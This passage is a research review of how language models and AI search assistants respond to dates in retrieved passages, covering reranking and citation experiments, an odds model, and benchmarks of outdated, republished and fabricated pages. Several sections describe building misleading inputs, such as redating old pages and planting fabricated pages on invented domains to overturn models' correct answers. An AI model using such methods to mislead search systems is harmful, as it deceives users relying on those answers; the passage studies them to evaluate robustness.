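The same study includes a simpler test with two Llama 3 and two Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers took pairs of DL21 passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant and asked each model which was more relevant. They then put 1 January 1980 in front of the passage the model had chosen and 1 January 2025 in front of the other, and asked again with the passages in the same order. The reversal rate is the share of pairs for which the model switched to the other passage.

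On average, Llama 3 8B reversed 25.2% of its choices, Llama 3 70B 21.0%, Qwen 2.5 7B 12.1% and Qwen 2.5 72B 8.9%. The larger model in each family reversed fewer choices overall, but for pairs rated "highly relevant", Llama 3 70B reversed more than the 8B model (29.6% versus 23.7%). On one query, the 70B model reversed 81% of such pairs.

This is stronger evidence than the list experiment, because neither the order nor the competing passages changed between the two rounds. The models also ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness in their answers. But the newer date always went to the passage that the model had rejected, so every reversal counted as a move towards the newer passage. When two passages are equally relevant, adding any text might reverse some of the choices. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) found that language models make inconsistent pairwise judgements even without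 dates, such as preferring A to B and B to C but C to A. Repeating the test with the newer date on the passage the model had chosen would show how many reversals happen even when the rejected passage isn't the newer one.

Since both passages in a pair were equally relevant, the test also cannot show that a date outweighs relevance. Neither experiment establishes the researchers' claim that the models treat dates as a strong signal that overrides evidence from the words and their meaning.

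### Which source a model cites first

Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, came closer to isolating the date, although they studied citations rather than reranking. All three work at Sprinklr, a software company, and their paper includes a checklist for marketers. They gave six models two versions of a product review as web search results, with only one feature differing between the versions. They replaced brand and publisher names with fictional ones, showed the versions in both orders, and recorded which one the answer cited first. Each comparison used 80 pairs of texts, three wordings of the question and five runs in each order, or 2,400 trials per model.

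When one version was dated 2026 and the other 2019, all six models favoured the newer one. A GPT-5 model had the weakest preference, with odds of 14.4 to 1, meaning it cited the newer version first about 94% of the time in a typical case. The estimated odds exceeded 10,000 to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. Odds this extreme are imprecise, but they show that these three models almost always chose the 2026 version.

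The effect was much smaller when only one version had a date. The odds in favour of a 2026 version over an undated one ranged from 1.15 to 13.0, and those of an undated version over a 2019 one from 1.31 to 2.32. Each preference was statistically significant in at most three of the six models. If the recent and old dates acted independently, multiplying these two odds should roughly give the odds for a 2026 version over a 2019 one. For GPT-5 Mini the product is about 5.5 (3.53 × 1.55), but the measured odds were 1,494. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on both versions having dates, which many retrieved passages lack.

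These results make it likely that at least some of the movement in the reranking study was a real response to dates. They do not show how much, because the models had little except the date to base a choice on, as with Chiang and Lee's invented entities. Newer is also usually better for product reviews. In some models, the order of the two sources mattered even more than their dates, with odds of at least 1,795 to 1 in favour of the source listed first.

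### How old are the pages that AI search cites?

If deployed search assistants favor recent pages, they might cite newer pages than ordinary search results show. Chen and colleagues compared Google's top ten results with the pages cited by three assistants with web search, using 100 requests for rankings of consumer electronics and 100 for rankings of cars. Software searched each page's code and visible text for a date, using the publication date over the modification date when it found both, and calculated the page's age on the day of the crawl.

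| System | Electronics: median age | Electronics: pages with a date | Cars: median age | Cars: pages with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 92.5% | 148 days | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93.0% | 162 days | 73.4% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 63.0% | 217 days | 42.6% |
| Google Search | 130 days | 61.5% | 493 days | 44.3% |

All three assistants cited newer pages than Google listed, and the gap was widest for cars. But these medians include only pages with a date, and for cars the software found no date on more than half of Google's results. If most of the undated pages were recent, the true median could be far below 493 days.

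The systems also drew on different kinds of site. In a separate set of 300 electronics queries, social platforms such as Reddit supplied 34% of Google's results but only 1% of Claude's citations and 8% of GPT-4o's. Independent media and review sites supplied 41% for Google, 65% for Claude and 57% for GPT-4o. Review sites may publish a new "best of" list every year, while a forum thread can stay in search results for a long time. Part of the age gap could therefore come from the kinds of site each system uses rather than from publication dates.

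An earlier report by the same group, *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), also gives a median of 62 days for Claude. The two reports probably share their data, so the match is not independent confirmation. Both concern shopping, where people often want recent advice, so their findings may not apply to questions about history or mathematics.

### The search engine's choice and the model's

Comparing cited pages with Google's results cannot show whether the assistant's own search engine returns newer pages or the model picks the newer ones from what it receives. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, separated these steps for the model GPT-5.4 nano with OpenAI's web search tool. They sent it 651 questions about home internet services 13 times each and recorded its queries, the pages returned and the pages it cited. All 22,315 pages it cited were among the search results.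 It received about 26 pages per question and cited about three, mostly from the top of the list.

Other assistants also draw mainly on their search results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the assistants cited between 1.7% and 34.0% of the pages their searches returned in real conversations, though some citations came from the model's memory.

Chen and Koudas ran GPT-5.4 nano's own queries through Google and found that 97% of the pages the model had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. Newer citations could therefore come from a search engine that ranks pages differently, even if dates did not affect which of the retrieved pages the model cited.

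The model has some influence on the search because it writes the queries. GPT-5.4 nano added the current year to 23% of its queries, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 2%. A query that contains "2026" should favour pages that mention 2026, so a model can make its results newer before it reads any of them. Separating the search engine's work from the model's is therefore a little artificial.

In 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, older pages received slightly fewer citations than newer pages on the same website. An increase in age of one standard deviation was associated with 5.1% fewer citations, while the same increase in how well a page's best paragraph matched the questions was associated with 15.5% more. The age effect passed four of the researchers' five robustness tests, so it may be real, but it combines the effects of retrieval and selection. For ChatGPT, how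 often and how high a page appeared in search results explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while all the page features together, including age, explained 2.8%.

Testing whether the model favours newer pages after the search requires comparing the pages it cited with those it received but did not cite. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, made this comparison using the data that ChatGPT's website sends to a browser. They ran 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, 20 times each on GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 in the fast "Instant" settings. They then calculated how well different features predicted which retrieved pages ChatGPT would cite.

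AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cited page scores higher on a feature than a randomly chosen uncited one, so a feature with an AUC of 0.5 predicts citation no better than chance. For newer dates, the AUC was 0.482 for GPT-5.3 and 0.535 for GPT-5.5, and neither differed reliably from 0.5. The length of a page's snippet in the search results was a better predictor (0.612 and 0.625), and so was the page's position in the results (0.561 and 0.623).

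This seems to contradict the huge odds that Vishwakarma and colleagues found, but real search results differ in much more than their dates. The search may also have removed most of the old pages. If nearly everything left is from the past few months, a model's strong preference for 2026 over 2019 would have little effect.

Observational figures can also overstate an effect. *CITECHOICE* (2026) replayed saved search sessions under controlled conditions and found that the apparent effect of a page's rank was larger in observational data than in the controlled comparisons. The effect of age could be overstated in the same way, since newer pages may also be longer, more relevant or higher in the list. But a replay starts from a fixed set of results, so it cannot show whether a new date would have changed what the search returned. Testing this would require changing the dates on live pages and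 tracking whether they are retrieved and cited.

Outside web search, models can lean towards older sources. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared scientific citations chosen by six models with those chosen by people. Where the citation marked a contrast with earlier work, GPT-5.1's choices were on average 2.8 years older than people's, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were 3.1 years older. Choosing papers for a scientific text is a different task from citing web pages, but the result is a reason to doubt that AI search cites recent pages because models generally favour new material.

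## When the newest passage is right and when it misleads

Preferring newer pages leads to right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others. How much weight a newer date deserves depends on how often the fact changes and how reliable the newer pages are. A short calculation illustrates how these two factors combine, using assumed rather than measured error rates.

### The odds for the newer passage

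Suppose a search returns two passages with different dates and different answers, and exactly one of them is right today. Let c be the chance that the fact changed between the two dates. Let e_o and e_n be the chances that the older and newer passages, respectively, were wrong when published. Assume the newer passage is recent enough that the fact has not changed since.

The newer passage is the right one if it contains no error and the older passage is wrong today. The older passage can be wrong today because the fact has changed, or because it misstated a fact that has stayed the same. Together these have a probability of c + (1 − c)e_o. The older passage is the right one if the fact has not changed, the older passage contained no error and the newer one does. If the two passages' errors are independent, the odds in favour of the newer passage are:

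(1 − e_n)[c + (1 − c)e_o] to (1 − c)(1 − e_o)e_n

With error rates of 5% and c = 0.04, the left side is 0.95 × 0.088 = 0.0836 and the right side is 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0456, so the newer passage is correct in about 65% of such conflicts. If c rises to 0.63, it is correct in about 97%. If c stays at 0.04 but half of the newer passages are wrong, as could happen when someone plants many new pages, the share drops to about 9%.

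The next table gives more combinations, all with a 5% error rate for older passages. The last three columns show how often the newer passage is the right one.

| Chance that the fact changed (c) | Chance that the older passage is wrong today | 5% of newer passages wrong | 20% of newer passages wrong | 50% of newer passages wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.04 | 8.8% | 65% | 28% | 9% |
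| 0.25 | 28.8% | 88% | 62% | 29% |
| 0.63 | 64.9% | 97% | 88% | 65% |

When c is zero, as for the director of an old film, the date doesn't help in choosing between two equally reliable passages. The newer passage is the better choice whenever its error rate is below the chance that the older passage is wrong today. For c = 0.04, that chance is only 8.8%, so the older passage becomes the better choice if newer pages are even slightly less reliable than older ones. For c = 0.63, the newer passage is still the better choice when half of all newer pages are wrong.

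The calculation assumes that a passage's date shows when its text was written, but republished text can be older than its date. If a fact has a 63% chance of changing within two years, a two-year-old text republished under today's date is wrong about 65% of the time, rather than the 5% its date would suggest. Republication therefore does the most damage on fast-changing facts, where a recent date would otherwise be most informative.

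Assuming that new pages are independent can also mislead. Five pages that copy the same mistaken source amount to one piece of evidence, but a reader that counts pages will treat them as five.

### How often answers change

The value c = 0.04 comes from Wikipedia. Ouyang and colleagues generated 16,896 questions from facts that had changed between the June and July 2024 snapshots. By August, 683 of the answers (4.0%) had changed again. If that monthly rate held, about 63% would change within two years, which is the higher value used above.

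However, the monthly chance of an update seems to fall over time. Ouyang and colleagues added about 20,000 new questions each month and kept checking the old ones. Dividing each month's updates by the number of questions already in the collection gives 3.0%, 2.6% and 2.4% for the next three months. One likely reason is that the fastest-changing facts entered the collection early, so later additions changed less often. The software may also have lost track of some facts when editors reworded the sentences.

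No single value of c can describe all these questions. If the answer to each of the original 16,896 had the same 4% chance of changing every month, we would expect fewer than one to change in all four of the following months, but 66 did. Counts such as a footballer's appearances can change every week during the season, while a company may keep the same chief executive for ten years. About 31% of the questions in the full collection concern sport and 24% concern finance.

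These rates are probably too high for ordinary facts, because the collection included only questions whose answers had just changed. But the rates don't account for changes that Wikipedia's editors did not record.

Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, approached the problem from the side of the question. They sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes by the expected time until the answer changes, from "within an hour" to "not expected to change". If changes come at a steady average rate, such a class can be turned into a value of c:

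c = 1 − exp(−g/T)

Here g is the gap between the two passages' dates and T is the average time between changes. For two passages a year apart, c is about 0.63 if the fact changes about once a year and 0.04 if it changes about every 25 years. The formula is crude for events on a fixed schedule, such as elections, where the calendar is more useful than the average.

How often an answer changes can also depend on when someone asks. The answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" may change several times a day during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues classed 1,121 of their questions, or 28%, as context-dependent in this way. Some may be misclassified, because Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times and any disagreement between runs made the question context-dependent, provided that the final labels were consistent with the researchers' rules. The questions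 were also either taken from existing test sets or generated, so the 28% is not an estimate of the share in ordinary searches.

The labels are approximate. Six graduate students checked 240 questions, and their majority choice matched the assigned class for 76% of the questions, or 81% when a neighbouring class also counted as a match.

Language models were much worse at estimating how soon an answer would change. Without examples in the prompt, six open-weight models chose the assigned class for 29% to 40% of questions. With examples, the best model, Gemma 3 27B, reached 52%. Many of its mistakes were small, and its score rose to 79% when neighbouring classes also counted as correct. This may be accurate enough to distinguish a question about a stock index from one about a birthplace, but neighbouring classes such as "a few months" and "a year" can lead to quite different values of c.

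Gemma also had trouble adjusting its estimate to the situation. Piryani and colleagues gave it the same question with two short descriptions of the circumstances, each calling for a different class. With examples in the prompt, it was right for 47% of the first descriptions and 45% of the second, but for both only 15% of the time. If its successes had been unrelated, it would have got both right about 21% of the time, so it seems to have often kept the same estimate when the circumstances changed. Larger and more recent models may do better, and a model can handle two conflicting passages well without being able to name a class. Still, these results give reason to doubt that a model's recency preference is finely adjusted to each fact.

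### The cost of one outdated passage

Ouyang and colleagues also measured what happens when a reader receives a correct passage together with an outdated one. The outdated passages are real earlier versions of Wikipedia text, taken from monthly snapshots. In their worked example, the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook lists his team as the Los Angeles Clippers in the July 2024 snapshot and the Denver Nuggets in the August one, and the number of NBA teams he has played for goes from five to six. Another edit only corrects "become a star" to "became a star".

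After the filters for spelling and pronouns, a small language model judges whether the sentences in each remaining pair differ factually. To train and test it, three people labelled about 2,000 such pairs. Only about one in five contained a factual change, which is one more reason to distrust a recent "last modified" date.

For each change of fact, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question with an old and a new answer. Further prompts checked that the two answers differed and that the question made sense on its own. People reviewed 500 of the results and found few faults. In the main test, the researchers used 10,000 questions and labelled each answer correct, unsure or wrong.

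The table compares two sets of three passages. The first set has the correct passage and two "distracting" passages, which are on a similar subject but do not answer the question. The second set replaces one distracting passage with an outdated one. Passages are in order of relevance, and the GPT-4o results come from a smaller sample of 1,000 questions.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
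|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% | 78.4% | 4.4% | 15.1% |

Adding one outdated passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points, even though the prompt gave every passage's date and asked for an up-to-date answer. Extra distracting passages did far less harm. Increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These models failed because they gave too little weight to the newer date, although passage order also affected how much accuracy they lost.

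The models did much worse when the correct passage was missing. Given one outdated and one distracting passage, Llama 3.1 70B gave a wrong answer 83.1% of the time and answered "unsure" 5.0% of the time. With no passages, it was wrong 28.6% of the time and unsure 62.0%. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as dangerous overconfidence, which is a little harsh. The snapshots span only June to November 2024, so the outdated passage was at most a few months old. For most facts, a page of that age is still right, and a model that always answered "unsure" would be useless. The failure rate is high because every question in the collection concerns a fact that changed.

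The same selection limits what the main test can show. In the odds model, c is effectively 1, and the newer passage is always right by design. A model with an extreme preference for newer passages would score almost perfectly, and the test would not detect the mistakes this preference would cause elsewhere.

Ouyang and colleagues showed each model the documents with a proposed answer and asked whether it was the most current answer the documents supported. Llama 3.1 8B rejected the outdated answer 58.5% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so 41.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.2% of the questions correctly when it had judged both the current and the outdated answer correctly, but only 24.7% when it had misjudged both. This suggests that judging which answer is current matters a great deal, although some questions may be harder in both tasks.

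The researchers also warn that their outdated passages are unusually similar to the correct ones, because both come from the same article. Sometimes they differ only in the date and a single name or number. On the web, an outdated page may come from another site, use different wording and mention old events that reveal its age. The range of 12 to 23 points comes from testing four models from 2024 on closely matched texts, so it could be higher or lower in an ordinary search.

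### When picking the newest page is enough

Hu and colleagues examined the dates in Ouyang and colleagues' collection and in LongSeal, another set of questions with many dated documents. In both, almost all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could answer correctly by picking the newest document, without working out whether its claim applied to the question or its source was reliable.

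Their own tests, called TREK, began with live web search on 144 English questions about fast-changing facts, taken from three existing collections. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of them correctly with OpenAI's search tool, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64.6%. To find out why the models missed the rest, the researchers checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence, then asked again with only the correct pages. If the model now answered correctly, they asked once more with the other search results added. A new failure would show that those results had misled it.

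GPT-5.4 made a mistake at the reading stage in 88.9% of its reviewed failures, and 27.8% involved a poor query or missing evidence. A failure could involve both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. Most of the reading mistakes came from misleading pages rather than from failing to understand the correct one. Search results change too quickly to compare different kinds of misleading page in a repeatable way, so Hu and colleagues built a second test with fixed documents.

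### Newer pages that are wrong

The fixed test uses the same 144 questions. For each one, the researchers collected the correct evidence and up to four kinds of misleading page. Their example concerns who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often:

| Kind of page | Claim in the example | How the researchers made or found it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Before February 2024, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins | A real page older than the correct evidence |
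| Off-target | In 2026, Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists | A real page that answers a slightly different question, usually newer than the correct evidence |
| Republished | In 2026, Coyne and Ghenea are tied | An outdated page with a new date and an invented web address |
| Fabricated | In 2026, John Hanes holds the record with six wins | A page with correct evidence in which a language model changed the answer |

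The off-target page about Taylor Swift shows that a recent, accurate page can still lead to a wrong answer. The question covers everyone who receives the award, including sound engineers, while the page covers only performing artists. The odds model assumes that both passages answer the same question, so it does not account for this kind of mistake.

Republication is largely automatic. A program takes up to five older documents for a question, prioritizing those that contain an earlier answer, and gives each a random date after that of the correct evidence but within the year the question asks about. When no such date is available, it uses one late in that year. It also changes explicit publication details in the text so they don't contradict the new date, but leaves the document's claims alone. If there are fewer than five suitable documents, it reuses some.

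This reverses the relationship between date and correctness in the earlier collections. A reader that always picked the newest document would usually get a republished or off-target page. Fabricated pages normally keep the date of the correct page they were made from, so a reader cannot use the date to tell the true version from the false one.

The researchers combined these pages in four ways, aiming for about 20 misleading pages in each combination. The models had no web access and answered directly from the documents.

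| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence alone | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With up to 20 outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With up to 10 outdated and 10 off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With up to 10 of those pages, 5 republished and 5 fabricated | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same documents with source addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

The outdated pages reduced GPT-5.4-mini's correct answers from 102 to 93. This is a surprisingly small loss for up to 20 pages, given how much a single outdated passage lowered the accuracy of the models from 2024. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but GPT-5.4-mini evidently performed fairly well when the misleading pages were older than the correct one.

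Replacing half of the outdated pages with off-target ones lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by another 9.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 16.7). Qwen3.8 27B lost only 2.1 points at this step, so the effect of off-target pages is uncertain and may vary a lot between models. Republished and fabricated pages had a clearer effect. The mixture that included them lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 21.5 points (interval 13.9 to 29.9) compared with outdated pages alone. A third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, showed the same downward pattern. GPT-5.4-mini recovered part of the loss when it filtered the documents before answering.

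The number and position of the documents do not seem to explain these drops. In a separate check on 64 questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 57.8% and 62.5% with 5, 10, 15 or 20 outdated pages, and between 57.8% and 60.9% when the correct evidence was at the beginning, middle or end. That is too few questions to reliably detect an effect of several points, but enough to detect one large enough to explain the drop to 43.1%.

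It is harder to say how much of that drop comes from false dates, because Hu and colleagues added two kinds of pages at the same time: republished pages, which put an old claim under a new date, and fabricated pages, which put an invented claim under a genuine date. Testing each kind separately, with the other pages unchanged, would show whether republication alone misleads these models. GPT-5.4-mini still answered 62 of the 144 questions correctly with both kinds present, so it cannot simply have been choosing the newest document.

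Hiding the source addresses reduced GPT-5.4-mini's correct answers by a further 13. The net loss was 11 on the 64 questions from SealQA, a collection designed to be difficult for search-based models, and two on the other 80 questions. The average drop of 9 points therefore does not describe all three collections equally well. For Qwen3.8 27B, SealQA accounted for 7 of the 12 lost answers.

### Swapping dates and swapping sources

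Hu and colleagues also swapped timestamps between correct and misleading documents without changing the main text, which lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping source domains lowered it by 23.6 points. The two swaps involved different kinds of misleading page, so these results don't show that sources influence the models three times as much as dates.

The researchers swapped timestamps when all the misleading pages were outdated. In that setting, the correct page is newer, so dates normally help identify the correct evidence. The swap makes the outdated page appear newer, so the dates become misleading. Swapping dates would be a poor test of harm for republished pages, because they already have newer dates than the correct evidence, and the swap could even help the model.

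They swapped domains in the setting with republished and fabricated pages. Those pages came from five invented sites with names such as "totally-real-news.info" and "definitely-not-fake.info", while the correct evidence had its real address. The swap therefore gave the correct page a plainly suspicious address and a false page a credible one. Swapping domains among genuine outdated pages would probably matter less, since it might only replace one newspaper with another.

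The two settings also gave models different amounts of evidence beyond the date or source. Outdated pages may mention old events or earlier seasons, which can reveal their age even under a false timestamp. A fabricated page is almost identical to the correct one, so the source address may be the best remaining clue. To compare the influence of dates and sources fairly, a study would need to swap both on the same documents and use source names that differ less extremely in credibility.

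The prompt is another reason for caution about the 7.3 points. The models had instructions to find the latest value that still held, use the document dates to order conflicting values, and ignore values that a later relevant document had replaced. Some of the effect of the timestamp swap therefore comes from the models following instructions. A model without those instructions might rely less on dates, although Chiang and Lee found strong effects in models that had been told only today's date.

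The same instruction could make republished pages more damaging. A model that follows it literally will treat an old claim under a new date as a replacement for the correct one. The prompt included no warning that a page's date might be false and no instruction to assess the source. Many real systems use similar prompts, because their developers ask for the latest information to prevent outdated answers.

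### How far the constructed pages resemble real ones

The suspicious domain names make some of the false pages unrealistically easy to recognise. Someone who republishes an old article to attract readers would normally use an ordinary-looking site, and a respectable site can accidentally put a new date on an old page. The condition without source addresses removes this clue, but it also hides the addresses of reliable pages. A typical web search probably falls between these two conditions.

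The fabricated pages may sometimes make a question impossible to answer. Each closely copies a correct page but changes the answer and any details that depend on it. A question can have five of these pages, and several may give the same wrong answer. If the source is hidden and no other document shows which answer is right, even a careful person would have little basis for choosing the original. Two annotators checked 30 randomly chosen questions and found none where the misleading pages stopped them from identifying the correct answer, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other questions may have become ambiguous. Even a perfect reader might therefore score below 100%, which matters when interpreting the score of 34.0%.

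Even the 70.8% score with only the correct evidence may be too low, because some reference answers are out of date. When the researchers reviewed errors in the reference answers, they found that 76% were answers that had changed since they were recorded. In another 10%, the pages that originally supported the answer no longer did. The researchers kept the original answers for the main scores, so a model could lose a point for giving newer, correct information.

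The researchers also chose the proportions of misleading pages. In the odds model, the value of a recent date depends heavily on e_n, and a prompt with five republished pages for one question has a far higher e_n than most searches probably have. TREK shows that models can fail badly under those conditions, but it does not estimate how often the newest page in a real search is wrong. The test covers facts that typically change over days or weeks, for which a new date would normally be most useful.

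## A recent date compared with a claim that still applies

A language model can order two contradictory passages by date, but the publication date is a much weaker guide to whether a single passage's claim still held on the question date. The prompt usually contains both dates but not the end of the period in which the claim is true, so the model has to estimate that end from background information about the subject or about how long such facts tend to last.

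*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) defines a task called fact duration prediction, in which a system reads a statement and predicts how long it stays true. For the statement that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens, the answer is four years. If more than four years have passed since the statement appeared, the system should have less confidence in it.

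The average time that claims stay true rarely shows when a particular claim expired. If medical guidelines change every ten years on average, at a steady rate, a guideline has a 74% chance of still holding after three years and a 67% chance after four. A reader with no other information should rely on it in both years, even if it changed between them.

Search can easily leave a reader with only the older passage. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a security engineer who asks whether a flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The original report of the flaw closely matches the question, but the note announcing the fix uses different words and ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents, so the reader never sees it.

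The newest source can also be the wrong one when the question is about the past. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) describes a medical negligence trial, which depends on the medical knowledge that was valid when the doctor acted. An answer based on the latest guideline could blame the doctor for not knowing something nobody knew at the time.

### Outdated passages and answers that were already right

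Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how models handle a single outdated passage. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each one, they wrote a question with a current answer and an answer that used to be correct. One reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies.

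Ahmed and colleagues first asked each model the questions without any documents and kept those it answered correctly. They then asked again with one outdated passage in the prompt. The overturn rate is the share of these correct answers that the model abandoned, including when its new answer was unclear. The researchers call these overturned answers "poisoned", although nobody planted or altered the passages. The passages are very short, and in the plainest version each is one line with a year and a recommendation, so the year is almost the only sign of its age.

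The table gives the overturn rates for medical questions. The header above the passage either was neutral or called the passage "most current", and some prompts also told the model to follow the passage if it conflicted with prior knowledge.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B (53 questions) | Qwen 2.5 7B (51 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral header | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" header | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral header, told to follow the passage | 66% | 75% |
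| "Most current" header, told to follow the passage | 66% | 76% |

With a neutral header, each model lost another 19 correct answers when instructed to follow the passage, and corrected no wrong ones. A model that obeys this instruction will give the outdated answer, so the higher rates partly measure obedience. The 30% and 37% better reflect how much the models trust an old passage without being told to. The prompts, as Ahmed and colleagues print them, include the passage's year but not today's date. Adding today's date might change even these rates, since it had a large effect on the models that Chiang and Lee tested.

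Outside medicine, Llama changed 15–17% of its correct answers under the neutral prompt and Qwen changed 29–44%, depending on the subject. With both the instruction and the "most current" header, the ranges rose to 20–42% for Llama and 35–62% for Qwen. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. With the same instruction and header, Llama 3.1 70B changed 58 of 64 correct medical answers and Qwen 2.5 72B changed 47 of 55, though both did better on software.

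The researchers also gave the models the current passage instead of the outdated one and again told them to follow it. None of the medical answers that had been right became wrong, and 97–100% of the others became right. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which version the search returns. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a reranker that takes dates into account.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine (89%), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper does not state which prompt produced these results. GPT-5.5 probably received the follow instruction, because the results come directly after those for the prompt with that instruction, and the medical rate is close to those of the two large open models under that prompt. If it did, the 89% shows that an accurate model will abandon correct answers when told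 to, but not how often an old page found in a search would mislead GPT-5.5.

### What the "most current" label shows about update wording

Once the models were told to follow the passage, calling it "most current" had no detectable effect. Llama abandoned 35 answers with either header, and Qwen abandoned 38 with the neutral header and 39 with the "most current" one. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the label does not cause the problem. They are right in the sense that the models also abandoned answers when outdated passages lacked the label.

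But without the instruction, the "most current" header raised Qwen's overturned medical answers from 19 to 31 of 51, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's rose only from 16 to 18 of 53. The header also put the words "Recommended approach" before the claim, so Qwen may have responded to those words, which sound more authoritative, rather than to the "most current" label.

The effect also seems to be confined to medicine. Across law, software and platform policy combined, Qwen abandoned 53 of 140 correct answers with the neutral header and 55 with the "most current" one. For Llama, the corresponding counts were 23 and 26 of 146.

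These results are weak evidence about update wording in general. The label was in a header, as if the retrieval system had added it, while update wording is usually part of the passage. Unlike "has since taken over from", "most current" also does not identify an earlier claim that the passage replaces. There was no competing passage, so the label could only make the model rely more on the passage than on its own knowledge, and it would probably have little effect on a model already told to do that. The samples are also small. For both models, the statistical uncertainty under the follow instruction is wide enough that the label could have raised the odds of an error by more than half or lowered them by more than a third.

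### Changing only the question date

In the tests above, the current and outdated passages make different recommendations, so a model could respond to the content as well as to the date. Ahmed and colleagues removed this difference for 50 reversals where official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave the model the same old passage and question twice, first with a question date before the change and then with one after it. In an invented example, if a treatment was recommended in 2015 and withdrawn in 2021, the question dates might be 2019 and 2023. The model judged whether the passage applied and chose between the old and new answers.

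The researchers ran this test in three formats. One gave only the dates of the passage and the question. The other two also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. They measured the result as a gap:

gap = share of old answers while the passage was valid − share of old answers after it expired

The gap would be 100 points for a model that always matched its answer to the question date, and zero for a model whose answers didn't depend on that date.

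| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |

With dates alone, Qwen 72B switched from the old answer to the new one on 6 of the 50 reversals, and Llama 70B on 7. With the end date stated, both models switched on all 50 in the table format, while in the sentence format Qwen switched on all 50 and Llama on 47.

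On the other 44 reversals in the dates-only format, Qwen gave the same answer at both question dates, so it was right once and wrong once on each. It chose the right answer 56 times out of 100, compared with 50 for a model that ignored the question date. The paper does not report whether the models mostly repeated the old answer or the new one. Giving the new answer is also wrong when the question date comes before the change, as in the negligence trial.

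Ahmed and colleagues describe this as a difference between having temporal information and using it. That is a little unfair, because the dates-only prompt leaves out the most important information, the date the recommendation ended. Even a careful person could not work out from "2015" and "2023" that a recommendation ended in 2021 unless they already knew about the change, and the test included all 50 reversals whether or not a model had learned about them. When the prompt states the end date, the model only has to check whether the question date comes before or after it. Large models from 2024 could do this reliably, as their high scores show, but the smaller ones often could not.

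The models seemed partly able to distinguish outdated recommendations from current ones. In a separate test, Qwen 7B saw one medical recommendation at a time, with the source's date and the question date, and labelled it current, superseded or uncertain. It labelled 86 of the 87 current recommendations "current", but only 10 of the 87 outdated ones. The current and outdated recommendations differed in content as well as date, so Qwen may have recognised the newer advice. Llama 8B labelled every outdated recommendation "superseded", but also 39 of the current ones.

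The models often followed passages that they had labelled "uncertain" or "superseded". Qwen had labelled 49 outdated recommendations "uncertain" on questions that it could answer correctly without documents. When given the passage, it abandoned the correct answer on 36 of them. Llama did the same on 35 of the 53 that it had labelled "superseded". But the labels and answers came from separate prompts, and the answering prompt again told the models to follow the passage.

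### What happens when the stated status is wrong

Models that readily follow statements about whether a claim still applies may follow them even when they are wrong. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with models acting as judges, which check whether an answer cites a document that is still in force. They used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of each old standard and its replacement, but the researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts stating that one had replaced the other.

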